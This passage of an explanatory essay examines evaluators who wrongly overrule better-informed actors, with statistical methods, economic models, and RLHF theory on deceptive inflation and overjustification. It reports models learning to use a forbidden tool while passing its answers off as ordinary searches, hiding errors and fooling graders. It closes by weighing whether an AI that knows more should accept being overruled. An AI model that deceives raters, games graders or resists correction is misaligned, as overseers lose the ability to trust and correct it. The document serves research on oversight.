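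The missing outcomes can be estimated from similar cases that went ahead, but only if the officers based their refusals on nothing relevant beyond the recorded data. For example, if 90% of approved borrowers with a certain credit score repaid, perhaps 90% of refused applicants with that score would have repaid too. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers cases in which a decision-maker, such as a judge, saw more than the record contains. Without an assumption like the one above, its method gives only a range of possible answers.

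The range can be too wide to be useful. Angelova and colleagues first assumed that every detained defendant would have behaved well, then that every one would have committed misconduct. On those assumptions alone, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the bail judges could have been doing worse than the algorithm.

After some overrides, people can still learn the outcome. In the folder case, the reviewer marked down the deletion after it had happened, so the company can still find out whether anybody missed the files. However, knowing the outcome can cause problems when somebody reviews the case again.

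### Reviewing a random sample again

The most direct method is to have a second reviewer judge a random sample of cases, using the full file for each and without knowing the first verdict. The sample should include decisions the evaluator approved, since a reviewer who sees only overrides knows the first verdict. The inspector general's study of insurance denials had this weakness. Including approvals also lets the organisation estimate how many bad decisions its evaluators approve.

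The file should contain everything the actor knew when deciding and nothing that came to light later. For the deleted folder, that means the whole conversation up to the deletion. If an important fact is missing from the file, someone has to ask the actor for it, and should ask about approved decisions as well so that the actor can't infer the verdict from being asked. Re-review works badly when the actor relied on tacit knowledge. For example, a second garage owner with the same clean diagnostic printout would probably release the car too.

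Second reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most when wrongful overrides are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 overrides are wrong, and the second reviewers judge 90% of cases correctly, whether the override was wrong or not. They will identify 45 of the 50 wrongful overrides but will also condemn 95 of the 950 sound ones. The organisation would conclude that 14% of its overrides were wrong, when the true figure is 5%. If it knows the reviewers' error rate from test cases with known answers, it can correct the estimate:

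(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

If the second reviewer judges each case first with only the information the original evaluator had and then with the full file, the results can also show which overrides came from missing information and which came from poor judgment or a different standard.

### Outcome bias

Reviewers who know how a case turned out tend to judge the decision by its result. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, could rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

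The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

More information about the decision wouldn't necessarily help. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the result was good. Participants who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count, so telling reviewers to ignore the outcome may not be enough. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of one of these experiments, mentions evidence of the same bias among basketball coaches, who are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow and uninformative one.

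The bias is also hard to spot in reviewers' written comments. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, had 62 Dutch doctors who supervise trainees assess six invented cases. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. Some supervisors read that the patient recovered, and others that the patient had a clot and got worse. Across the six cases, trainees' scores averaged 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where 6 is a pass. Yet about 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the outcome.

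Reviewers who know that a decision ended badly will be too ready to uphold a wrongful override of it, and if they know it ended well, they may condemn a sound one. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, advises organisations to hide the outcome and have an independent panel assess each step of the care in a structured way. Hiding the outcome is easy when the evaluator vetoed the decision, because a decision that was never carried out has no outcome.

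### Letting some overrides lapse

An organisation can find out what blocked decisions would have led to by cancelling a small random sample of overrides and recording what happens. The auto parts retailer did this on a large scale when it ignored its merchants' overrides in some stores.

Suppose a company's reviewers make 10,000 overrides in a year. The company lets 200 of them lapse at random, and 60 of those decisions prove right. The best estimate is then that 30% of all the overrides, or about 3,000, were wrong. The standard error is:

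√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.032

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 6 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 24% and 36%. Halving the margin would take about 800 lapses, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

Under the break-even rule from earlier, this estimate means that overruling all of these decisions does less harm than allowing them all, as long as a wrongful block is less than about 2.3 times (70/30) as harmful as a wrong action. Given the margin of error, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.2.

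But 140 wrong decisions also went ahead, so the company should use this method only where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. It might let an AI agent carry out a blocked deletion if there is a backup, but not a blocked payment to a stranger. The 30% then applies only to the kinds of override the company was willing to let lapse. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* proposes a similar limit for lenders, who would approve a few applicants below the usual threshold, but only those who meet a lower minimum.

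Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, describe a real trial of this kind at a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. For two months in 2004, loan officers at eight branches had to divide the new applicants they rejected into two groups. They put 705 in the "egregious" group, for reasons such as suspected fraud or very heavy debts, and these applicants were not eligible for a loan through the trial. The other 787 were marginal cases. A computer program randomly picked 325 of them for the officers to approve.

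The staff followed that instruction in only 53% of cases, making 172 loans. They had a financial incentive to avoid risk, and the lender let them make the final decision. The repayment records therefore cover the applicants whom the staff were most willing to reconsider, who were probably safer than the rest. A company that wants to learn about all its overrides has to ensure that the ones it selects for cancellation are actually cancelled.

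The marginal loans appeared profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary ones. Profit across the whole group is a better test here than whether each borrower repaid, because a bad loan can still be repaid by luck.

The trial also gave some idea of what applicants lost by being refused. Six to twelve months later, surveyors interviewed applicants the program had picked for approval and applicants it had left rejected, without telling either group about the experiment. Those picked were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and about 6 points less likely to report hunger in their household, but they did somewhat worse on measures of depression and stress. These comparisons include everyone the program picked, whether or not they got a loan, so the staff's choices don't bias the results.

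*Microcredit in Theory and Practice* describes a lender near Manila that built random approval into its credit-scoring system. Applicants whom a statistical model rated neither clearly good nor clearly bad had a preset chance of approval. If that chance differs between groups, the analysis has to adjust for it. For example, a lapsed override with a one-in-four chance of selection should count twice as much as one with a one-in-two chance.

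### Comparing lenient and strict evaluators

An organisation can sometimes learn how blocked decisions would have turned out without cancelling any overrides. If its evaluators receive similar cases at random, the lenient evaluators let through some decisions that the strict ones would have blocked.

Suppose a lender assigns 2,000 applicants at random to two loan officers, with these results:

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
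|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 300 | 200 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 90 |
| Approved and repaid | 640 | 710 |

Each group should contain about the same number of people who would repay a loan. The strict officer approved 70 fewer people who repaid, so that officer must have turned away about 70 more who would have. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 40 either way. D'Amour explains a more general version of this result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. A randomised comparison of two groups of human decision-makers can show the difference in their errors, even though nobody sees what would have happened to the people they refused.

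The figure of 70 is only a difference between the officers. To find out how many of the strict officer's 300 refusals were wrong, the lender would need to know how many of the 1,000 applicants would have defaulted if all of them had received loans.

Angelova and colleagues had the same problem with bail judges and solved it by estimating the misconduct rate under a hypothetical judge who released everyone. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for groups of defendants with different risk scores, which let them estimate how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's release rate.

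In the lending example, the default rate rises from 8.6% to 11.3% as the approval rate rises from 70% to 80%. If that trend continued in a straight line, 16.6% of borrowers would default at 100% approval, or 166 out of 1,000. The strict officer approved 60 of them, so the other 106 would be among the 300 refused applicants, and the remaining 194 would have repaid. If the *number* of defaults rose in a straight line instead, there would be 150 defaulters, and 210 of the refused applicants would have repaid. We can't tell from the data which line is right, and with only two officers the estimate would be very rough.

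Angelova and colleagues had better data, with 62 judges and 37,855 cases. The judges released 83% of defendants overall, so the researchers didn't have to extend the trend very far. The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned judges almost at random. Even so, most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably which judges did worse than the algorithm.

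Economists often use comparisons like these. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) is a guide to the method and its assumptions. The usual version requires assigning cases to evaluators at random. If the strictest officer gets the riskiest applicants, some of that officer's apparent strictness is a response to riskier applicants. The method also requires *exclusion*, meaning that evaluators affect the outcome only through the decision to block or allow. A judge who sends released defendants for drug treatment might violate this assumption, because the treatment itself could reduce misconduct.

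The usual version also assumes *monotonicity*, meaning that a stricter evaluator blocks everything a more lenient one would block. Without it, the 100 extra refusals in the lending example could be the net result of many more disagreements between the officers, in both directions. Angelova and colleagues avoided this assumption because it would have required all the judges to be equally good at predicting misconduct. They had to assume instead that the trend was reliable and that the judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required.

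Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024) developed tests that jointly check random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity. A failed test would show that the comparison was flawed, but not necessarily which assumption had failed.

Monotonicity should be easier to check for LLM judges than for human ones. D'Amour points out that nobody can see how a loan officer would have decided the same case under different conditions, whereas developers can rerun an AI system on old cases. A developer could give the same runs to a strict judge and a lenient one and count the violations, which are the cases where the lenient judge rejects something the strict one accepts.

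### Testing whether the actor knows more

An organisation can also test whether its actors have useful information that its evaluators can't see, even if nobody knows what that information is. Comparing how often each side is right isn't enough, because an actor can be less accurate than an evaluator and still know something the evaluator doesn't.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that equals X + U plus random noise. An algorithm sees only X but uses it well. An expert sees both X and U but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The expert may make worse predictions overall because of this crude use of X, but those predictions still contain information about U that no algorithm could get from X alone.

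The test starts from the hypothesis that the actor has no such information:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Here Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the actor's decision and X is everything in the evaluator's view. The formula states that, among cases that look the same to the evaluator, the actor's decisions have no relationship with the outcomes. Alur and colleagues check this as follows:

1. Match the cases into pairs that look as similar as possible in the evaluator's view.
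2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the actor's two decisions.
3. Count how many decisions are now wrong, and compare the total with the number of errors the actor really made.
4. Repeat the coin tosses and the count many times. If random swaps almost never do as well as the actor's real decisions, the actor probably knows something that isn't in the view.

For example, two patients with internal bleeding look the same on paper. A doctor admits one, who later needs urgent treatment, and sends home the other, who recovers. Swapping the decisions would turn two correct decisions into two errors. A doctor who couldn't tell the patients apart would have been just as likely to admit the wrong one. Swapping doesn't change the number of errors if both patients have the same outcome or the doctor makes the same decision about both.

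Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and sex, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted in that time.

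| Who was admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors were less accurate than either rule, mainly because they admitted many patients who turned out not to need admission. A hospital that judged them by accuracy alone might let the score overrule them.

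But the doctors knew things that the score left out. The researchers used the nine facts to match the patients into 1,808 pairs. Swapping the doctors' decisions within pairs would have added errors in 66 pairs and removed them in only 4. If the doctors had known nothing extra, those 70 pairs should have split about evenly. None of 1,000 rounds of random swaps did as well as the doctors' real decisions, which gives a p-value of about 0.001.

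Some of those pairs weren't exactly alike, but the 1,000 closest pairs all matched perfectly, and their split was almost as lopsided, at 42 to 2. With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061, so a small organisation could easily miss a real difference in knowledge. The study doesn't identify what the doctors knew. They may have known which patients were taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and aren't part of the score.

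The result is a good reason not to let the score overrule doctors automatically. It doesn't show that any particular override would be wrong, or that the doctors should always have the final say. Extra knowledge may also have zero boundary regret, meaning it wouldn't change the best decision.

Selective labels can spoil this test as well. The hospital researchers had a usable outcome for both admitted and discharged patients. The emergency doctor decided whom to admit, but a specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed an urgent procedure, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. A company whose evaluators have vetoed many of its actors' decisions may have to run the test on decisions that it randomly allowed to go ahead.

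The actor's decision can also change the outcome. If admitting patients prevented some of them from getting worse, those admissions would look like mistakes. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for this.

Matching is much harder when the evaluator sees a long document such as an AI agent's log, because few logs are nearly identical. One alternative is to match cases by the evaluator's own estimate of risk, since Alur and colleagues note that X can be a prediction instead of the raw data. But a positive result would then be harder to interpret, because the evaluator might have lacked the important fact or seen it and ignored it.

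### Signs in individual cases

Most of these methods estimate how often overrides are wrong but don't identify which ones are. To catch a wrongful override before it takes effect, an organisation has to look for warning signs in the case itself.

An evaluator's written reason can help detect a wrongful override if it is specific enough to check. The reviewer of the deleted folder might have written "no sign that the user agreed". This reason depends on the reviewer not having seen something, so somebody should search the rest of the log before the mark counts. "The user said to keep the folder" would be stronger because it refers to something the reviewer saw. "The agent needed fresh written approval" would show that the reviewer applied a different standard, which no further search of the log could settle.

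The South African lender made its loan officers record a reason for each rejection and whether the case was egregious or marginal. A company could use similar labels to choose which overrides to check first. It shouldn't rely on the labels completely, because evaluators, like the Dutch supervisors, don't always know what influenced their judgments.

Evaluators should also be able to answer "cannot judge from this view", much as the anaesthetists could call a case impossible to judge. This would have been the best answer for the reviewer with ten lines. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model of hiring advice, the algorithm can similarly recommend hiring, recommend against it or make no recommendation. When an evaluator answers "cannot judge", somebody with a fuller view has to take over the case, because simply blocking the action would have the same effect as an override.

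But evaluators may rarely choose this option, because a partial view can look complete, as the clip of the swerving driver did. So an organisation should also check whether overrides are more common when evaluators see less of the case.

Suppose reviewers see only the last 50 steps of each AI agent's run. They overrule 4% of the runs that fit within that limit and 12% of the longer ones. The missing steps might explain the difference, but longer tasks may also be harder, so agents may make more real mistakes on them. Showing reviewers the whole log for a random half of the longer runs would help separate these explanations. If they overruled 7% of those runs and still overruled 12% of the other half, the missing steps would account for about 5 of the 12 percentage points.

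The company could then re-examine the cropped runs that reviewers had overruled, starting with those where the reviewer cited a lack of evidence. If it has matched pairs of correct and faulty runs, it can also measure paired discrimination with and without the earlier steps. The fall from 12% to 7% may understate the number of wrongful overrides that cropping causes, because reviewers with the full logs would also catch some bad decisions.

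## What do people and AI systems learn from being wrongly overruled?

A wrongful override can do harm after the case is over, because the actor may behave differently next time. Economic models from the 1990s predict that employees will sometimes tell a poorly informed boss what she already believes, or stop investigating if they expect her to overrule them. Training can give AI systems similar habits, and a theorem describes which habits to expect from RLHF when raters see only part of what happened.

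### Telling the boss what she expects

Employees have a reason to conform when their supervisor's opinion determines their pay, as Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A firm that wants an employee to investigate a question thoroughly has to reward good reports. If nobody will learn the right answer, the supervisor can only compare each report with her own rough estimate, so the employee earns more by reporting what he thinks she believes.

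*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a simple case in which a boss pays an employee according to how close his figure is to hers. Suppose an engineer inspects an old bridge and estimates that it can carry 100 tonnes, with a typical error of 10 tonnes. His boss has her own estimate, with a typical error of 20 tonnes, and nobody will test the bridge to failure. He overhears a remark suggesting that her figure is about 60 tonnes, though his guess at her figure could easily be off by 20.

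If he gives his boss's opinion the weight it deserves as evidence, his best estimate of what the bridge can bear is about 96 tonnes. But if his bonus shrinks with the square of the gap between his figure and hers, he earns the most on average by reporting his best guess of her figure, which is about 78. Her opinion justifies lowering his estimate by four tonnes, and the bonus accounts for the other 18. She may then take his report as independent support for her own low figure and turn away loads that the bridge could bear.

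If he hadn't overheard the remark, his best guess of her figure would have been his own 100, and he would have lost nothing by reporting it honestly. A boss in this model should therefore keep her opinion to herself until she has the report. *Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their views obvious. It suggests that they do so because their own bosses may think less of a manager whose staff disagree with her.

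The problem arises when no one ever learns the right answer, as usually happens after a veto. The manager's opinion then remains the only standard for judging the employee who proposed the blocked project.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up performance pay. An engineer on a fixed salary has no reason to adjust his figure, but he also has less reason to inspect the bridge carefully. Ewerhart and Schmitz replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000) that a well-designed contract can secure both hard work and honest reports. In Häfner and Taylor's later model, from *On young Turks and yes men* (2022), paying for research again gives the adviser a reason to misreport it, by exaggerating the findings for costly projects and playing them down for cheap ones. How much conformity a firm must accept therefore depends partly on which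 contracts it can use.

Advisers may distort their advice even when no bonus is at stake. Suppose an engineer knows that a little-known supplier is slightly better than a famous one, and his manager would agree if she had his information. She can also cancel the purchase, and is more likely to if he recommends the supplier she has never heard of. If he would rather have either supplier than none, he may recommend the famous one. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) show in *Pandering to Persuade* that an adviser can have this incentive even when both sides would be better off with the other option.

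### Investigating less

An employee who expects to be overruled may not bother to find out what the right decision is. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a boss and an employee who each investigate a set of possible projects. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the employee does so with probability e. If the boss learns, she picks her own favourite. If only the employee learns, she approves his. The employee keeps investigating until the cost of a little more effort equals its expected benefit:

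(1 − E) × b = marginal cost of effort

Here b is how much the subordinate values his favourite project. When the boss investigates more often, the subordinate's work is wasted more often, so he does less of it.

Suppose his favourite is worth 80 to him and 90 to the boss, while her own favourite is worth 100 to her. Reaching a probability e takes him 50e² in effort, so he chooses e = 0.8 × (1 − E).

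| How often the boss learns enough to choose | How often the employee does | Boss's expected profit, before the cost of her own effort |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 72 |
| 25% of the time | 60% | 65.5 |
| 50% of the time | 40% | 68 |

A boss who investigates a quarter of the time does worse than one who never investigates. She gains a little when she replaces her subordinate's preferred project with her own, but loses more because he finds fewer projects.

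This boss overrules the employee because their aims differ and she knows enough to prefer something else. When she lacks information, she approves whatever he suggests. But his incentive depends only on how often his work is wasted. A badly informed boss who rejected a quarter of his good proposals would discourage him just as much, and her expected profit would fall to 40.5 because she would have nothing better to replace them with.

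Closer checking improves behaviour in cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast these cases with their model, in which more checking can discourage effort.

The prospect of being overruled can also make employees secretive. In the model, β is the share of his benefit that an employee still gets when his boss picks her favourite, and he gains from informing her only if β is greater than e. With the boss who investigates a quarter of the time, e is 60%, so an employee whose β is 30% does better to keep quiet. If a boss also makes decisions when badly informed, such silence would widen the information gap and lead to more wrongful overrides.

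In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested the model in a laboratory. Participants played in pairs and could each pay to improve their chance of learning what the projects were worth. Between 30% and 50% of subordinates paid nothing, depending on the version of the game. A small improvement cost so little that paying nothing was almost never the best choice, so lacking authority discouraged these people more than the model predicts.

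People also seemed to dislike being overruled in itself. Among participants who had handed their authority to a partner, those who were then overruled were less likely to hand it over again than those who had learned nothing about the projects, even though the partner's favourite project paid both groups the same. Regret is one possible explanation, since someone who never finds out which project was best for them can't regret losing it. The partners in control were choosing the project that paid themselves most, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to an evaluator who means well but lacks information.

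### What RLHF rewards when raters see only part

An AI system can acquire similar habits without modelling what its raters think, because RLHF makes highly rated behaviour more common. Lang and colleagues worked out the effects of this when raters have only a partial view.

Let s be a trajectory, o the part of it that the rater sees, and B(s′ | o) the probability that the rater then gives to some trajectory s′. If G is the true value of a trajectory, the rater's estimate is the weighted average described earlier:

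Ĝ(s) = the sum of B(s′ | o) × G(s′) over every possible trajectory s′

Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they reflected G. With unlimited comparisons, it instead learns Ĝ, up to a constant that doesn't affect what the agent should do. Developers want the *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G, written J, but training favours the one with the highest average Ĝ, written Ĵ.

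The rater can misjudge a trajectory in either direction:

- *Overestimation error*: E⁺ = Ĝ − G if the rater's estimate is too high, and otherwise zero.
- *Underestimation error*: E⁻ = G − Ĝ if the rater's estimate is too low, and otherwise zero.

In the folder example, the rater who saw only the last ten lines valued the approved deletion at −3.5 instead of 1, an underestimation error of 4.5. Suppose the agent could ask the user again just before deleting, so that the agreement appeared in those ten lines. If the interruption reduces the value to the user by 0.3, asking again is worth 0.7, and the rater would value it correctly. Deleting straight away is still the better choice, but asking again gets the highest rating, so training on these ratings would teach the agent to ask for permission it already has.

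### The theorem

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that training favours with the truly best policy, and define two ways in which it can go wrong:

- *Deceptive inflation*: it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and looks better to the rater.
- *Overjustification*: it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but is truly worse.

Asking for permission twice is overjustification, because it removes the rater's error of 4.5 but makes the actual outcome worse by 0.3. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could explain her recent work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan her next steps. If she spends the whole hour on the details of last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan.

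The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, that the truly best policy doesn't have the highest possible Ĵ, and that the policy that training favours doesn't have the highest possible J. Under these conditions, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any trajectory, the rater's estimate equals the true value plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives:

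Ĵ = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

The favoured policy has a higher Ĵ than the best policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher than the best policy's, or its E⁻ lower. A higher E⁺ is deceptive inflation, since Ĵ is also higher, and a lower E⁻ is overjustification, since J is also lower.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, state the same result as an inequality. A rater can prefer a worse policy only if the rater's errors favour it by at least as much as the true value it loses. The size of the errors therefore limits how bad the learned habits can be.

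### A silent log

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with an agent that installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, its library for numerical work. The rater sees only a log. By default, NumPy's installer prints errors but no success message, so the rater can't tell a successful installation from no attempt. The agent can turn on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text the rater would rather not read.

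Installing Python alone is worth 1. Successfully adding NumPy brings the total to 6, and a failed attempt brings it to 0. Suppose attempts succeed half the time and the verbose log of a success lowers the total by 1. A sceptical rater thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning a successful installation, so they value the log at 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. A trusting rater puts the chance at 90% and values the log at 5.5.

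| What the agent does after installing Python | True average value | Value to the sceptical rater | Value to the trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with the default log | **3** | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Installs NumPy with the verbose log | 2.5 | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 1 | 1.5 | **5.5** |

From the sceptical rater's feedback, the agent learns to use verbose logging, which wastes 0.5 in reward but stops the rater from mistaking successful work for no work. With the trusting rater, the agent learns to skip installing NumPy, because a silent log earns 5.5 and an attempt might produce a visible error. This is deceptive inflation, with an overestimation error of 4.5. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because even the trusting rater slightly undervalued the default installation.

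With these numbers, the agent switches from verbose logging to skipping NumPy once the rater's trust passes 30%. The best policy doesn't win at any level of trust short of certainty about the installer itself, because skipping NumPy always produces the silent log, whereas the default installation produces it only when it succeeds. Making a sceptical rater more generous would therefore replace verbose logging with an even worse habit, skipping NumPy.

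In a second example, a suspicious evaluator can punish a correct decision to stop. The agent has installed the drivers for a graphics chip, worth 1, and can try to add CUDA, software that lets programs use the chip. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, which lowers the total after a failure to −5.

If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly, the agent should stop, because an attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But stopping leaves a log with no mention of CUDA. A rater who is 90% sure that such a log hides a failure values it at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. An open attempt looks better, so the agent learns to try the installation anyway.

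If the chance of success is 50%, an open attempt is the best choice. But a rater who thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt gives that log −2 and a visible failure −4. The agent then learns to hide its errors, and would do so unless the rater put the probability that a silent log hides a failure above about 83%.

### Modelling what the rater saw

Lang and colleagues also tried telling the training method what the rater could see and how likely the rater thought each explanation was. They tested this in four simulated cases, with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly:

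| Task and rater | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the rater's view |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy, sceptical rater | Uses verbose logging | Installs with the default log (best) |
| NumPy, trusting rater | Skips NumPy | Installs with the default log (best) |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, rater 90% suspicious | Attempts the installation | Stops (best) |
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, rater 50% suspicious | Hides errors | Hides errors |

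The change restored the best policy in three of the four cases. In the NumPy task, the method can calculate the value of a successful installation from the rater's feedback. It can infer from other logs that Python alone is worth 1. If the sceptical rater values a silent log at 1.5 and thinks there is a 10% chance that the installation succeeded, a successful installation must be worth 6, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5.

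In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two outcomes. Suppose the rater thinks they are equally likely and values the log at 11. Both outcomes could be worth 11, but the rater's choices would be the same if an ordinary success were worth 1 and a success with errors suppressed were worth 21. A training method that settled on the second pair of values would teach the agent to suppress errors.

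Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty *ambiguity*. In their notation, it consists of every change to G that could come from different state rewards without changing the rater's estimate of any possible view. More comparisons of the same kind can't remove it. The theory predicts ambiguity in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. Some value functions that fit the feedback can lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

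When there is no ambiguity, slightly wrong assumptions about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the values learned. A real person's beliefs are much harder to specify than an artificial rater's. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), studies which models of human beliefs are good enough.

The theorem has been proved only for an idealised rater who weighs every possible trajectory and computes an average. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and expect real problems to be at least as bad. The theorem does not show how often the two policies differ in practice, or answer separate questions such as whether an AI has reason to avoid being switched off. It also does not cover raters who see everything so far but wrongly predict the consequences, a problem that *RLHS* (2025) addresses.

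### Evidence from language models

Li and colleagues tested what happens when training rewards only visible results. Their three small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered questions by searching for information but also had a forbidden tool that gave them the correct answers. Training increased their use of this tool from fewer than 1% of cases to at least 99.7%. The share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from between 16% and 33% to almost zero. In 5% to 15% of cases, the trained models also presented the forbidden answer as the result of an ordinary search.

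In a role-playing test where models could hide mistakes or bad motives from a user, the largest model's deception rate fell from 69% to 31% after training. The question-answering result still clearly shows that an agent can learn a bad habit from wrongful approvals when its reward doesn't depend on how it got its answer.

Models learn more slowly when a grader rejects their correct answers, especially early in training. Developers often train models on problems with checkable answers and use a program to mark the responses. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the responses one such program had marked wrong in a mathematics dataset were correct. The usual training method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If only one answer in four is right and the program rejects it, all four score zero and the model learns nothing from that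 question.

When a grader's errors are random, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains, they weaken the training signal by a simple factor:

1 − share of wrong answers approved − share of correct answers rejected

A grader that is right 70% of the time in both cases has a factor of 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. This factor is the same quantity as paired discrimination. The judge that saw only a support agent's reply scored zero on skipped checks, so training on its verdicts would not teach the agent to make them.

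Errors caused by missing information are rarely random. A reviewer who never sees the start of a log will mark down every deletion the user approved there, and an agent can learn to avoid whatever the reviewer keeps rejecting. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such consistent errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models on arithmetic. In one experiment, the grader rejected correct answers that used a common equation format. The models stopped using that format, then learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect grader.

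In a more extreme experiment, the grader rejected every answer it classified as English. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese, while the other, OLMo, learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the grader's language detector. Both eventually got much better at arithmetic, but after a longer delay. The researchers measured only whether the arithmetic was correct. A correct answer in Chinese is much less useful to someone who reads only English, so Qwen had learned something close to overjustification.

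An actor can avoid rejection only if evaluators still accept some correct behaviour. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there and can't improve. An agent whose reviewers never see the user's permission could be in a similar position if it had no way to ask again.

Consistent wrongful approvals did more damage in these experiments. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model still did most sums properly but stopped improving too soon. This doesn't prove that wrongful approvals are always worse for training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of models trained on programming tasks, cautions that its results can't separate the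 effects of the two kinds of error.

Occasional accurate feedback can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one at every tenth training step, which mostly restored the progress of models that had stopped improving too soon. In cases where accuracy had collapsed, preventing the collapse required the perfect grader at every second step. Both remedies were for wrongful approvals, and the graders were programs marking arithmetic, so it is still unknown how much accurate feedback would offset a human reviewer's missing information.

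## Should a better-informed AI accept being overruled?

Suppose the agent from the earlier example is about to delete the old exports when a reviewer tells it to stop. The agent knows that the user agreed to the deletion, but the reviewer doesn't. In the simplest mathematical model, an AI always does well to let a human overrule it, but only because the human knows everything relevant. When the AI knows something the human doesn't, always deferring can be a mistake, even if the AI wants exactly what the human wants. The case for accepting the override anyway depends mostly on facts that these models leave out, most importantly that nobody can yet verify what an AI wants.

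### The original off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

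Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows the value of U will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

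Δ = 7 − max(4, 0) = 3

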